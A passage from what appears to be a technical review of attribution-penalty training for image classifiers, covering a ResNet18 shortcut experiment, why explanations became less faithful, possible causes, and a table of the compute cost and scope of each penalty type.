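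The clearest case is the ResNet18 trained with all four terms on images where a coloured square matched the item 95% of the time. Accuracy rose, the network relied more on the object and less on the square, and the attribution shifted to the object, but faithfulness fell. The unpenalized network's explanations had accurately highlighted the square it was using. Penalized training changed the explanation more than it changed the network's behaviour, so the new map understated how much the square still mattered. An attribution map from a penalized model can therefore look better than one from an ordinary model but be less informative about the model it explains.

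#### How much of this to blame on the gradient

The object-only images did better than the attribution terms with the same masks, so a lack of information in the masks cannot explain why the attribution terms improved accuracy so little. But Dembinsky and colleagues trained only with plain gradients, so their experiment cannot show whether another attribution, such as path attributions or finite differences, would have changed behaviour more.

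The results for integrated gradients suggest that the networks did not escape the penalty mainly by flattening their outputs around the training inputs. If they had, integrated gradients should have kept highlighting the shortcuts, since they average the gradient along a path. Integrated gradients instead improved in much the same pattern as the plain gradient. Maps made by covering parts of the image and measuring the change in the output improved less. This suggests that the outputs still responded to the shortcuts when a large patch changed at once.

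Automatic differentiation omits the boundary term in ReLU networks, but this omission is unlikely to be the cause either. The ViT uses GELU, so its penalty had the full gradient, and it led to the same broad conclusions. This is weak evidence, because the ViT was also pretrained and had less room to improve.

Normalization and penalty strength remain possible causes. A normalized penalty can fall when the slope on the object rises, even if the slope on the shortcut stays the same. The penalty on attribution outside the object was also sometimes a hundred times smaller than the task loss, although Dembinsky and colleagues found that raising λ soon stopped changing the explanations. The results do not show that attribution penalties in general fail to change behaviour, since penalties on internal directions changed it in work on bird photographs and sycophancy.

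### What each penalty constrains and costs

The table below gives the number of large linear operations per training step in a 50-layer network, where an ordinary step takes 99. These counts are a rough guide to running time. Heo and colleagues found that training on skin images took 2.3 times as long with a plain-gradient penalty, close to the factor of 2 in the table.

| Penalized quantity | What it constrains | What it leaves free | Operations |
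|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gradient | The slope of a class score at the training inputs | The output away from those inputs, including saturated features; shifts common to all logits, if the penalty covers only one | 199 for one logit |
| Loss gradient | The same slopes, weighted by the model's errors | Any feature, on examples the model already fits well | 199 |
| Softplus gradient | The slope of a smoothed network, including the effect of units opening and closing | The weight on a feature, if closing units lowers the slope instead; the slope after a return to ReLU | 199 |
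| Exact path attribution | A feature's net contribution between the reference and the input | Slopes that cancel along the path; features that equal their reference value | 4,079 for 20 points, 59,799 for 300; 199 in a ReLU network without biases and with a zero reference |
| Single-sample expected gradients, squared | The squared slope at random points between training examples | The output away from the lines between examples; the exact value of an attribution with a nonzero target | 298 |
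| Finite difference of the loss | The average slope over a short step from each training input | Changes beyond the step or in other directions; examples the model already fits well | 248 |
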